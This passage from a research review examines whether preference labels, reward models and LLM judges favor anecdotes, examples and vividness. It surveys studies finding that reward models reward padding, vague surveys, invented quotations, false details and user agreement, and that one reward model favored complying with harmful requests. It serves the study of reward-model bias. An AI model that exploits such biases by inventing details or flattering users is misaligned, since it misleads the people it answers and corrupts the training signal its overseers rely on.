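*Auditing Counterfire* (Verma, Jaidka and Churina, 2024) compares an engaging style of counter-argument, which puts questions to the reader, with an evidence-based one. Reddit users wrote some of the counter-arguments, and GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, wrote the others. In 10,000 rankings by 1,879 crowd workers, the evidence-based style had the better average rank, although the paper concludes that readers preferred the questioning style. On a scale where lower is better, the evidence-based style averaged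 2.19 and the questioning style 2.24 when people wrote the counter-arguments, and 2.56 and 2.93 when GPT-3.5 did. The study also can't isolate the effect of anecdotes, because the instructions for the evidence-based style allowed either personal or statistical evidence.

### From persuaded readers to paid annotators

Persuasion experiments usually show each person one message and then ask what they believe or intend to do, whereas annotators only pick the better answer. Someone who already supports lower speed limits can prefer one answer to another without changing any belief, and someone who opposes them can still recognize which answer is better argued. A vivid answer may therefore win a comparison without persuading anyone, or lose one even though it would persuade many people.

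Comparing answers side by side could reduce the effect of vividness by helping annotators notice that one answer has a reason the other lacks. It could also increase the effect, because a vivid scene stands out when the other answer has none. No persuasion experiment described here shows which tendency is stronger.

Anecdotes and vivid detail should sway annotators less because they normally decide with both answers still on the screen, where a story's advantage in memory matters little. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023), in *Stories, statistics, and memory*, argue that stories distort beliefs because they come to mind more easily than statistics. Blondé and Girandola likewise found larger vividness effects in experiments where people remembered more of the message, and they cite a 1980 experiment in which vivid information influenced judgments only after a delay. Chatbot answers are also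 mostly text, and Shen and colleagues found no significant effect for printed narratives.

Emotional distance probably matters too. In the studies that Freling and colleagues reviewed, statistics were usually more persuasive than anecdotes when the problem was someone else's, as it is for an annotator who reads a stranger's question about chest pain. Users who ask about their own health are closer to the problem, so developers who train on these users' ratings may get labels that favor anecdotes more than paid annotators' labels do.

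The annotators' background could also matter. *The Influence of Affective and Cognitive Appeals on Persuasion Outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 133 samples from 22 countries, found that emotional appeals worked better than reasoned ones in collectivistic societies and about as well in individualistic ones. This evidence is indirect, because an emotional appeal need not contain a story, but it is a reason to expect different labels from annotators in different countries.

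If these results did carry over to reward models, even a small preference for vividness could matter. Blondé and Girandola's estimate without outliers implies that vivid answers would be preferred 55% of the time. That corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2, which optimization could amplify into a habit of writing vividly. But Smith and Shaffer's averages imply that if one person read a plain, strong message and another read a vivid, weak one, the first would agree more with their message about 74% to 79% of the time. That corresponds to a gap of at least 1 point in favor of the strong argument. Optimization would amplify this gap even more, and vividness would decide the outcome only between arguments whose quality annotators could not tell apart.

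## Do preference labels favor examples and anecdotes?

Preference datasets record which answers annotators chose, whereas persuasion experiments can only suggest which ones they will choose. Two recent studies searched preference datasets for features that the chosen answers share. Answers with more examples are chosen more often, and so are anecdotal comments on the discussion site Reddit. Both advantages are modest, and other differences between the answers might explain them.

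### Finding preferences nobody suspected

Most research on biased labels tests a bias that researchers already suspect, such as annotators' preference for long answers. This approach misses biases that nobody suspects, which may be why the usual lists of biases don't include a preference for anecdotes. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that starts from the data instead.

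1. *Turn each pair of answers into a difference.* An embedding model converts each answer into 1,536 numbers, chosen so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's gives a record of how the two differ.
2. *Break the difference into a few parts.* A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild this record from 32 features, with only about four active for a typical pair. This restriction pushes each feature toward a single recognizable contrast. The feature is positive if the first answer has more of it and negative if the second has more.
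3. *Describe each feature in words.* A language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a short description. Another model uses only that description to judge 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature if these judgments correlate with its actual values.
4. *Check whether the feature predicts the label.* For each feature, the researchers fit the formula

P(first answer wins) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count).

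A positive β means that answers with more of the feature tend to win, even after allowing for their length.

The researchers translate β into a change in win rate. A change of +10 points means that the first answer wins 10 points more often when it has more of the feature than when its rival does. The researchers shuffled the order of the answers, so neither position has an advantage, and the two win rates should be about 55% and 45%. The answer with more of the feature therefore wins about 55% of the time, not 60%.

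The 32 features capture much of what is predictable about the labels. The researchers compared them with a reward model trained on the same data, using AUC, a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672 across five datasets and the reward model 0.766, so the features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. That share ranged from 30% on one dataset to 93% on another.

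The features also partly match the reasons people give. Some annotators had explained their choices in writing, and a language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in each pair. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

### Anecdotes on Reddit and elsewhere

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. The clearest sign of a preference for anecdotes comes from Reddit, where each pair consists of two comments on the same post. The comment with more upvotes wins, and the researchers kept only pairs in which the winner had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser. One feature, active in 18% of pairs, distinguishes comments that offer anecdotes or encouragement from comments that offer concrete guidance. With length held constant,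 the anecdotal or encouraging comment gains 10 points.

This result favors the vividness view over the by-product view, which predicts little or no advantage at equal length. But the advantage is small, and the method can't show whether voters liked the storytelling or the encouragement, because the feature combines both. A comment that says "you'll get through this" is encouraging without telling a story.

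The table lists the other features most closely related to anecdotes, personal experience or examples. A minus sign means that answers fitting the description lose more often, so a minus beside "no anecdotes" counts in favor of anecdotes. PRISM contains conversations about controversial topics and values, HH-RLHF comes from the AI company Anthropic, and PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena ask two language models the same question and vote for the better answer.

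| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Gives a long explanation or a personal anecdote | +29 | 20% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement, not concrete guidance | +10 | 18% |
| Reddit | Gives general advice, not personal anecdotes | +7 | 23% |
| Reddit | Leaves out real-world references and anecdotes | −3 | 12% |
| PRISM | Gives impersonal, practical advice, not anecdotes or digressions | −6 | 10% |
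| PRISM | Shares personal experiences or opinions | +2 | 11% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives guidance or asks questions, without personal opinions or experiences | −3 | 13% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives structured detail with examples and tools | +3 | 14% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a specific tactic or example | +1 | 11% |

Most rows show a preference for anecdotes or examples, but many of the effects are small. Only 12 of the 25 Reddit features and 7 of the 22 Chatbot Arena features have a statistically significant relationship with the label, so an effect of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

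The Reddit features also conflict. Anecdotes gain 10 points in one row, while advice without anecdotes gains 7 in another. Both can hold because each feature contrasts two kinds of answer and is active in different pairs. For example, an anecdote may beat a dull instruction on one post, while sensible general advice beats a rambling story on another.

The largest effect in the table, 29 points, is hard to interpret because the feature's description combines length and anecdotes. The adjustment for length should have removed any advantage from extra words alone, but it assumes that each extra word changes the log-odds of winning by the same amount. If going from 20 words to 120 helps a comment more than going from 400 to 500, the feature's estimated effect will still include some of the benefit of length.

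Reddit votes are also a poor guide to how paid annotators judge language models. People write the comments, so an anecdote may describe something that really happened and provide some evidence. Someone who posts about a divorce may want to hear from others who have been through one. A reward model trained on these votes could score a language model's made-up divorce story just as highly.

Reddit users' preferences often don't carry over to other datasets. Movva and colleagues used a language model to look for the same features in several datasets, and found that preferences in Reddit and Chatbot Arena tended to be the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. For example, flippant jokes made answers more likely to be preferred in Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF.

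A dataset can show whether annotators prefer anecdotes only if its paired answers differ in their use of them. In Community Alignment, a single language model wrote all the answers and was instructed to express diverse values. None of the features found in that dataset is about anecdotes. Its annotators may still like or dislike anecdotes, but they saw few pairs that differed in this way.

### Concrete advice beats reflection

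Preferences for direct, practical answers are much stronger than the Reddit preference for anecdotes. In Community Alignment, direct answers with concrete suggestions gain 36 points over answers that turn to ethical or philosophical criticism. Practical details gain 25 points over cultural or spiritual reflections, and actionable steps gain 17 points over abstract advice about mindset. Even on Reddit, concise and direct advice gains 31 points, three times as much as anecdotes or encouragement.

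These results partly fit the vividness view, because concreteness is part of vividness. But advice like "book the airport shuttle before Friday" is concrete and useful without being a scene or a story, so the evidence view explains a preference for it more naturally.

In Community Alignment, answers in "narrative prose, not lists" lose 48 points, the largest effect of any feature in that dataset. "Narrative" here means written in paragraphs instead of bullet points, so the result isn't evidence against stories. The preference could still count against anecdotes, simply because they are hard to tell in bullet points.

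### Measuring the preference for examples

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) took the more usual approach of choosing the traits in advance. For each of 40 traits, such as "provides more examples", a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) picked the answer that showed more of the trait or marked the trait as not applicable. The researchers then compared these picks with the preference labels.

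They summarize the comparison in a number called strength. It is the product of relevance, which is the share of pairs in which the model picked one answer, and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. With two equally likely options, kappa is

2 × (share of picks that match the label) − 1,

so it is 0 when the picks match half the time and 1 when they always match.

In a sample of 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, one answer provides more examples than the other in 42% of pairs. Kappa for this trait is 0.24, so the answer with more examples wins about 62% of those pairs. The trait's strength is 0.10.

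Multiplying by relevance stops rare traits from dominating the results. The more offensive answer wins 87% of the time on Chatbot Arena, but only 70 of the 10,000 pairs differ in offensiveness, so the strength is 0.005. This weighting is sensible for summarizing a dataset, but it can hide a strong preference about a rare trait. If a preference for anecdotes applied to only one pair in fifty, its strength could never exceed 0.02.

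For the traits most relevant here, each cell of the table therefore gives the win rate of the answer with more of the trait, followed in brackets by the share of pairs that differ in that trait. In the MultiPref dataset, several people and a language model judged the same pairs.

| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 58% (96%) | 68% (96%) | 64% (94%) |
| More structured formatting | 62% (71%) | 75% (47%) | 73% (20%) |
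| More examples | 62% (42%) | 75% (46%) | 70% (28%) |
| More confident statements | 62% (43%) | 65% (22%) | 61% (44%) |
| More factually correct | 68% (30%) | 76% (14%) | 76% (26%) |
| More emotion | 58% (11%) | 72% (10%) | 50% (15%) |
| Conclusions without full reasoning | 37% (2%) | 24% (2%) | 28% (4%) |

Unlike Movva and colleagues' results, these figures are not adjusted for length, and answers with more examples are usually longer. As a rough check, suppose that the answer with more examples were always the more verbose one, that verbosity had the same effect in every pair, and that examples had no appeal of their own. The answer with more examples would then win 58% of the time on Chatbot Arena, but it actually wins 62%. It also wins more often than verbosity predicts on MultiPref, by 7 points, and on PRISM, by 6.

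That leaves only a little room for a real preference for examples. Pairs that differ noticeably in their examples probably also differ more than average in length, so length would matter more in them. Formatting is an even more serious rival explanation, because structured answers win at least as often as answers with more examples in all three datasets, and a model that gives five examples often puts them in a list.

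None of the 40 traits is about anecdotes or vivid detail. Emotion comes closest, with a clear advantage on MultiPref and none on PRISM. "Provides more examples" also covers plenty of dull material, since an answer that lists six prime numbers provides more examples than one that lists two.

### Judging the traits themselves

The results depend on whether Gemini labels the traits correctly. To check, two of the researchers labeled ten traits in 101 pairs without seeing Gemini's labels. When both they and Gemini labeled a trait as applicable, they chose the same answer as Gemini 95% of the time for verbosity but only 64% for factual correctness. They did not check the examples trait.

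The apparent preference for factual correctness may therefore be partly a preference for answers that look correct to a language model. In the datasets, those answers also tended to be longer, more structured and more confident, and to have more examples. Appearances can mislead people too. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that annotators were less likely to notice factual errors in assertively worded answers.

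Assertive wording matters for anecdotes because people usually tell them without hedging. If a confident story makes an answer seem more accurate, asking annotators to focus on accuracy won't remove the story's advantage. But people don't always prefer confident answers. Movva and colleagues found that definitive answers gained 8 points on Reddit, while answers in PRISM that asserted definite opinions instead of staying neutral lost 8 points.

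### Experts, other people and language models

On the vividness view, annotators are swayed because they are hurried, so more expert annotators should be harder to sway. Findeis and colleagues tested whether expertise matters using 10,000 MultiPref conversations, each judged by two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 language model. They arranged the human judgments into two sets of expert labels and two sets of non-expert labels.

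| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16 and 0.15 | 0.16 and 0.17 | 0.21 |

These figures measure how strongly the annotators favored each trait. All the annotators favored the same traits, the experts usually least and the language model most. The researchers suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules than experts, and that language models may follow even simpler ones. If so, replacing human annotators with a language model could make the labels favor surface features more, even if the model agrees with people most of the time.

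The differences are small, however. The more verbose answer won about 66% of the time with experts, 69% with non-experts and 70% with GPT-4 Turbo. Expertise also made little difference to the preference for examples. That trait is not among the five on which the annotators differed most, so its strength varied by at most 0.06 across the five sets of labels, or about 7 percentage points in win rate.

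Individuals can differ more than these groups do. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, against the strong majority preference. This preference also varied with age, gender and education. Dislike of cultural or spiritual reflections varied with education and political views. The annotators' country made a significant difference for five features, none of which involved anecdotes or emotion.

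### Do the labels reward good reasoning?

Neither study measures whether an argument is sound. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. In the 2026 version of their paper, they explain that correctness might dominate the labels on such questions and that text embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Embeddings are probably no better at capturing validity. An embedding of speed-limit answer B would reflect the girl and the red ball, but an embedding of answer C would be unlikely to reveal that C's conclusion doesn't follow.

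Feedback Forensics comes slightly closer with its trait for giving conclusions without full reasoning. In all three datasets, answers with more of this trait win only 24% to 37% of the time. This mildly supports the evidence view, because it suggests that annotators want reasons. But the trait measures missing reasoning rather than bad reasoning. Answers C and D both give reasons, so an annotator who consistently penalizes bare conclusions could still be misled by either.

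The trait is also difficult to measure. Gemini detected a difference in just 2% of the 10,000 Chatbot Arena pairs, or about 200. When Findeis and colleagues used the toolkit to compare language models, they repeated the analysis with a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. With Gemini as the judge, GPT-5.1 Chat was barely more likely than the older GPT-4o to give conclusions without full reasoning, with a strength of 0.05. The strength was 0.58 with Claude, which is too large a gap for both judges to be measuring the same thing.

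### From correlation to reward

Both studies are correlational, and an example from Community Alignment shows how correlations can mislead. Answers that emphasized environmental sustainability lost 34 points. Hostility to environmentalism seems an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. One person had asked for help building a website, and the losing answer began with the website's environmental impact.

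Anecdotes might also correlate with preference labels without being the reason for them. A response with an irrelevant anecdote might lose because the anecdote is irrelevant, and one with a good anecdote might win because its writer knows the subject. Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model can still learn the correlation.

The researchers trained a reward model on votes from Chatbot Arena, where voters often preferred an answer that complied with a harmful request to one that refused. The model chose the safe answer on only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest contrast between complying and refusing, and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, while its performance on other subjects stayed about the same.

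Because only the labels changed, this is causal evidence that a pattern in a limited number of labels can greatly alter a reward model. Refusing and complying are very different responses, though, so anecdotes may have a smaller effect. Reversing the labels on Reddit's most anecdotal pairs would show how much a reward model learns from them, but Movva and colleagues did not try this.

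## Do reward models prefer illustration, or length, formatting and vagueness?

A pattern in the preference labels may become a strong preference in a reward model, a weak one or none. Researchers can test this directly, because a reward model will score any text they give it. None of the experiments described here tested anecdotes, analogies or examples as such, and two of their results on other features suggest opposite conclusions. Reward models chose vague answers over specific ones far more often than people did, which suggests they don't favor vivid detail. But one leading reward model gave higher scores to answers with invented details.

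### Changing one feature at a time

High-scoring answers are often longer, more confident and better informed all at once, so a correlation can't show which of these raises the score. A counterfactual pair is two versions of one answer that differ in a single feature, so a difference in score should come from that feature. Speed-limit answers A and B are roughly such a pair, since they differ mainly in illustration.

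Researchers usually have a language model write the second version. A model asked to add jargon may also fix a typo or smooth out a clumsy sentence. If the reward model then prefers the new version, it may be responding to those repairs rather than to the jargon.

Bharadwaj and colleagues handle this with a protocol called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), which rewrites each answer twice.

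1. A language model answers the question.
2. It rewrites the answer to add the feature.
3. It rewrites that version to take the feature out again.
4. The reward model scores the two rewritten versions, and the researchers set the original aside.

Both versions now show the rewriter's habits, so the effects of those habits on the scores should roughly cancel out. As a made-up example, suppose polishing adds 0.5 points to any answer and jargon adds 0.2. The jargon version would then score 0.7 points higher than the original, mostly because of the polish, but only 0.2 points higher than the other rewritten version.

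The correction works less well if adding a feature and removing it have different side effects on the text. This could be a particular problem for anecdotes, because cutting a story out of an answer may leave an awkward gap that the reward model might penalize.

### What people and reward models chose

Bharadwaj and colleagues made 100 pairs of answers for each of five features, using GPT-4o to write and rewrite them. The questions for length, list formatting and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions were mostly about research on language technology. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. The researchers then tested three LLM judges and four reward models, all four trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

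The table shows the skew, the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature won. The reward model figures are averages over all four models.

| Feature | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 89.5% | About the same |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Probably under a third |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Agreement with the user | Somewhat less than people | About 50% |

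The human figure for vagueness is inferred from the gaps between reward models and people, which average 20.5 points over the five features, or 102.5 points in total. Length and jargon account for 53 of these points and lists for none, which leaves about 50 for vagueness and sycophancy together. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the sycophancy rates for reward models and people as similar, so vagueness must account for most of the 50.

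The reward models' only strong preference in the table is for lists, which people also prefer. Otherwise, the models differ from people mainly in not disliking features that people dislike. They are nearly indifferent to jargon, which people rejected in about four out of five pairs. They slightly prefer longer and vaguer answers, but with only 100 pairs per feature, chance could shift each figure by up to 10 points.

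Miscalibration, the share of pairs in which a model's choice differed from the human majority's, averaged 39.4% for the reward models. It was 12.6% for lists, 40.6% for sycophancy and more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. These figures need a baseline. If the reward models' choices on the jargon pairs had nothing to do with people's choices, the two would still differ in

0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 = 0.49,

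or 49% of pairs. So on jargon, the reward models matched people no better than an unrelated set of choices would have. The same calculation for lists gives 19%, which means that the low miscalibration there mostly reflects a shared liking for lists.

The researchers also measured how strongly the amount of each feature correlated with which answer won. The average correlation was −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for a reward model's. On average, then, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of these features, while the reward model was more likely to choose it. This difference in direction matters more than the difference in size, which the researchers describe by saying the features are nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices.

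The training data suggests how this could happen. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. But when a rewriter added jargon to an answer and tried to change nothing else, people chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time. One likely explanation is that jargon in ordinary answers tends to come with expertise. A reward model could then learn to reward the jargon itself, and it could learn to reward anecdotes in the same way.

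The LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the more sycophantic answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people were evenly split.

### Vague surveys over specific answers

The vagueness pairs are the most relevant to anecdotes, because a reward model that favors vivid detail should prefer the specific version. GPT-4o was instructed to write the vague version as an overview that sounded comprehensive and touched on many aspects without explaining any. The specific version had to go deeper into the most relevant aspect at roughly the same length, so length is unlikely to explain the result.

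One question was how researchers had studied programs that generate clarifying questions. The specific answer explained, among other things, how newer language models had improved these programs. The vague answer had eight headings, such as data, applications and challenges, with little under each. Most human raters chose the specific answer, but the reward model chose the vague one.

Answers here seem to have scored well for covering many points, and anecdotes cover few because they use many words on one case. An answer with a line each on safety, noise, air quality and journey times might therefore outscore one that tells the story of a girl chasing a red ball into the street.

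But this result has three weaknesses. The vague answer in the example has headings and the specific one has paragraphs, so the reward model may have been responding to the format. The human judgments are also less independent than those for the other features, because the questions required expert knowledge and the researchers judged these pairs themselves. They could presumably recognize an answer that GPT-4o had made vague on purpose. Finally, the specific details were technical, such as the names of language models. A reward model that gives no credit for these could still give a higher score to an answer that describes a child in danger.

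The training data may also have contributed to the reward models' preference for vague answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024), for a "concreteness bias", which sounds much closer to what the vividness view predicts. The Skywork collection includes that paper's examples, which aim to correct such biases, so the four reward models may have learned to penalize concrete detail. This can't be the whole explanation, because the LLM judges, which are general-purpose chatbots, also favored vague answers.

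### Length, hedging and agreement in newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested an older reward model, DeBERTa, and four recent ones, three from Skywork's second generation and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). Most of the tests used questions with known answers, so the researchers could see when a surface feature outweighed correctness.

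The length test used grade-school math problems, each with three answers: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. A model without a length bias would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often with or without the padding. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the answers had ordinary lengths, but it usually preferred the padded correct answer to the incorrect one. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

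This counts against the by-product view, which assumes that illustrated answers gain reward partly by being longer. If a reward model penalizes padding, a story's extra words could lower the answer's reward. But the penalty may not apply to all kinds of question. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, rewards from one of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still rose with length (a correlation of 0.27). That could be a remaining bias, or the longer answers could have been better.

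The results on confidence fit the by-product view better. Fein and colleagues compared plainly stated answers with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same answer hedged. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. An unhedged anecdote might therefore score higher because of its tone alone.

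The researchers also tested whether reward models favor the right amount of confidence. They added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label scored highest. Ideally, a reward model would favor high confidence on questions it gets right and low confidence on those it gets wrong. The last column of the table shows how close each model came to this ideal, with 1 being a perfect score.

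The other two columns are about sycophancy. Here the user suggested an answer, and the researchers kept only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion | Confidence matched correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% | 0.07 |
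| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% | 0.35 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% | 0.18 |

Even the best model abandoned a correct answer about a quarter of the time because the user had suggested a wrong one. The same tendency could favor a story that confirms what the user already believes, regardless of how good the story is as evidence.

Two further biases have less to do with illustration. Moving the correct option to a different position changed the results by 2% to 28%. Rewards also varied with how much an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. For each of ten language models, the researchers measured how probable an answer was under that model compared with the other nine. The correlation between this measure and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4. If one of those models tends to illustrate its answers,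 a reward model could favor illustrated answers because they resemble that model's writing.

These biases are also linked. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) reports that penalizing length in training made a language model more confident and less accurate. An anecdote can affect length, confidence and agreement at once, so matching two answers on length alone wouldn't isolate its effect.

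### Letting a language model look for biases

The researchers chose all these features in advance. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) instead uses a language model to suggest features. The model reads several answers to the same question, along with their rewards, and suggests features that the high-scoring answers share. Another language model then adds each suggested feature to existing answers. The search keeps features that raise the reward but that an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates unfavorably. It then tries variations on them and repeats the process.

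Wang and colleagues ran the search on Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 rankings at the time. Across 20 topics, the search found 17 candidate biases. On new questions, 10 of them both raised the reward and lowered the judge's preference for the answer by statistically significant amounts. Unlike RATE, this method compares the original answer with a single rewrite, so the rewriter's polish could affect the results. To limit this, they used three rewriters from different companies and required the effect to appear with at least two of them.

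The oddest finding was a preference for three spaces between words. On questions about politics, the extra spaces raised the average reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points, although the judge preferred the spaced-out version only 2% of the time. In workplace emails, the same change lowered the reward by 3.7 points. The effect of list formatting also depended on the topic. Lists added 2.3 points to answers to how-to questions and almost nothing on a broad mixture of prompts. A preference for anecdotes could also be limited to some topics, in which case an average over all kinds of question would hide it.

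*RewardExplainer* trains a language model to explain why one answer scored higher than another. It then tests whether adding the feature named in the explanation to the losing answer raises that answer's reward, and whether removing it from the winning answer lowers the winner's. Even after training, only 38% to 48% of the explanations passed both tests. Plausible explanations of reward model scores are therefore wrong more often than not, which is a good reason to be wary of the plausible idea that anecdotes raise scores.

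From 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers identified six ways in which an answer might gain reward without getting better: padding, prestigious language, decisive wording, repeating the user's own details or feelings, widening the scope to related matters, and stating uncertainty precisely. Widening the scope resembles the broad coverage of the vague answers. The paper's example of stating uncertainty precisely is a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence" that nothing in the question supports. Rewarding this seems to conflict with the penalty for hedging, but perhaps the made-up precision raises the score more than the admission of doubt lowers it.

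More broadly, the same reward model favored plain, direct answers without embellishment or digression, which should count against a decorative scene. But it also favored a friendly, conversational tone, which might help a personal story.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a stricter method. A language model must write each suspected pattern as a one-line program that returns true or false for any text. Ravuru and Srivastava developed the method mainly for text classifiers but also applied its first stages to the preference data in RewardBench 2. Those stages find patterns in data, but a model trained on the data may not use all of them. In their classifier experiments, BERT relied on 9 of the 10 patterns tested, while RoBERTa, trained on the same data, relied on only 6. Likewise, a reward model trained on Reddit votes wouldn't necessarily learn Reddit's preference for anecdotes.

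### Invented details

The finding closest to a preference for anecdotes comes from one of Wang and colleagues' 20 topics, questions about plausible events that never happened. One person asked whether a newspaper had quietly corrected a poll on its website. The original answer was that the assistant could not provide information about specific articles. The rewritten answer added a quotation, "That's false," attributed to the editor-in-chief, Jane Doe. Unsourced quotations like this one raised the average reward by 1.1 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter, but the judge preferred the answers with them only 8% to 18% of the time.

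The researchers suspected that the effect of the quotations was part of a broader pattern, so they tested answers with specific, false details about the made-up event. These details raised the average reward by 2.5 points. For a gap of that size, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would choose the answer with the false details about 93% of the time, but the judge chose it 16% of the time.

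This matters for anecdotes because a language model has no neighbors or patients, so any story it tells about its own is invented. A reward model that gives extra points for an invented editor might do the same for an invented neighbor. Under the critical questions for argument from example, it would be rewarding a false premise.

The result covers only one reward model, and the questions were artificial. The reward model was also compared with an LLM judge rather than with people, although few people would want a fake quotation.

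Many of the original answers were brief refusals or admissions of ignorance, and this reward model seems to reward almost anything added to such an answer. For example, when people asked for confirmation of a conspiracy theory, adding advice to see a mental health professional if the topic was distressing raised the reward by 2.5 to 3.2 points, more than the fake quotations did. The reward model may therefore reward any appearance of help, rather than details in particular. This problem should be smaller in the test of false details, because the researchers told the rewriters to keep the length, the tone and any refusal unchanged.

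Another of the 10 biases comes closest to a preference for examples. On questions about whether AI is conscious, short explanations in brackets raised the reward by 1.5 to 2.2 points, while the judge preferred them only 26% to 39% of the time. Some of the brackets contain examples, such as "statistical models and learned weights" after a mention of algorithms, but these examples are far from vivid.

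The preferences for invented details and for vague surveys may be compatible, because the alternatives were different. The vague survey competed with a specific answer to the same question, while the invented quotation often competed with an admission of ignorance. In both cases, the preferred response looked more like a full and confident answer. If reward models respond to that appearance, an anecdote should do well against an answer with little content and badly against one that covers more ground. This is only a conjecture, and the two studies used different reward models.

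### Could the searches have missed anecdotes?

None of the biases described here involves anecdotes. This would be good evidence for the by-product view if the searches were likely to find such a bias, and there is some reason to think they were. Wang and colleagues' 20 topics included medical advice and relationship problems, where a story might well appeal, and they found no bias in either that passed their checks.

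But their search was poorly suited to anecdotes. The researchers steered it away from features that would require major changes to an answer, and a story usually takes several sentences. The search also depends on what the sampled answers contain. To test it, the researchers planted preferences for features such as bullet points in a reward model. The search identified the planted feature most reliably when many of the sampled answers had it and many did not. If few of the answers contained a story, the search had little chance of detecting a preference for stories.

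How a study defines bias may matter most. Wang and colleagues counted a feature as a bias only if the reward model favored it and the LLM judge did not. If the judge also favors anecdotes, their search would discard them however much reward they earned. Comparing reward models with people has the same problem. Of the five features Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, lists had the highest skew but the lowest miscalibration, because people liked them just as much. If the vividness view is right, anecdotes would show the same pattern, since reward models would have learned that preference from people.

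## Do reward models and LLM judges notice a broken argument?

If reward models and LLM judges reliably notice bad reasoning, a vivid scene can do little harm, because the broken argument will lower an answer's score more than the scene raises it. Reward models are fairly good at identifying correct solutions to mathematics problems, but on open-ended arguments, language models often disagree with people and sometimes reverse their verdicts when the two sides swap places.

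Noticing a broken argument can involve three different abilities.

1. *Spotting a wrong answer.* The conclusion is false, as when a calculation ends in 42 and the right answer is 36.
2. *Spotting a bad step.* A statement along the way is wrong, whatever the conclusion. If speed-limit answer A gave a car at 30 km/h half the energy of a car at 50, a judge could find the mistake with a calculator.
3. *Spotting an unsupported inference.* The premises may be true, but they give too little reason to believe the conclusion. Answer C, for example, assumes that drivers who ignore the current limit will obey a lower one.

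Spotting wrong answers doesn't help distinguish the four speed-limit answers, since all of them say yes. C and D fail because of an unsupported inference, the hardest of the three problems to test for.

### Wrong answers and missing steps

*RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on whether they could detect subtle differences in content. Even the best struggled to beat chance when style interfered. Models trained directly on preference pairs did better than the usual kind of reward model.

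Accuracy near 50% could mean that content had no effect on the reward models' scores, or that content favored the right answer and style favored the wrong one equally strongly. In the second case, a plain, sound answer could lose to a polished, unsound one. But the result describes the reward models of 2024, and developers have since tried to remove some of these biases. Fein and colleagues found that several newer models even penalized padding.

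Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because solutions are definitely right or wrong. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied reward models that had learned from correct and incorrect solutions instead of people's preferences. Such a model estimates

P(solution is correct | question).

An outcome reward model makes one estimate for the whole solution, while a process reward model makes a new estimate after each step.

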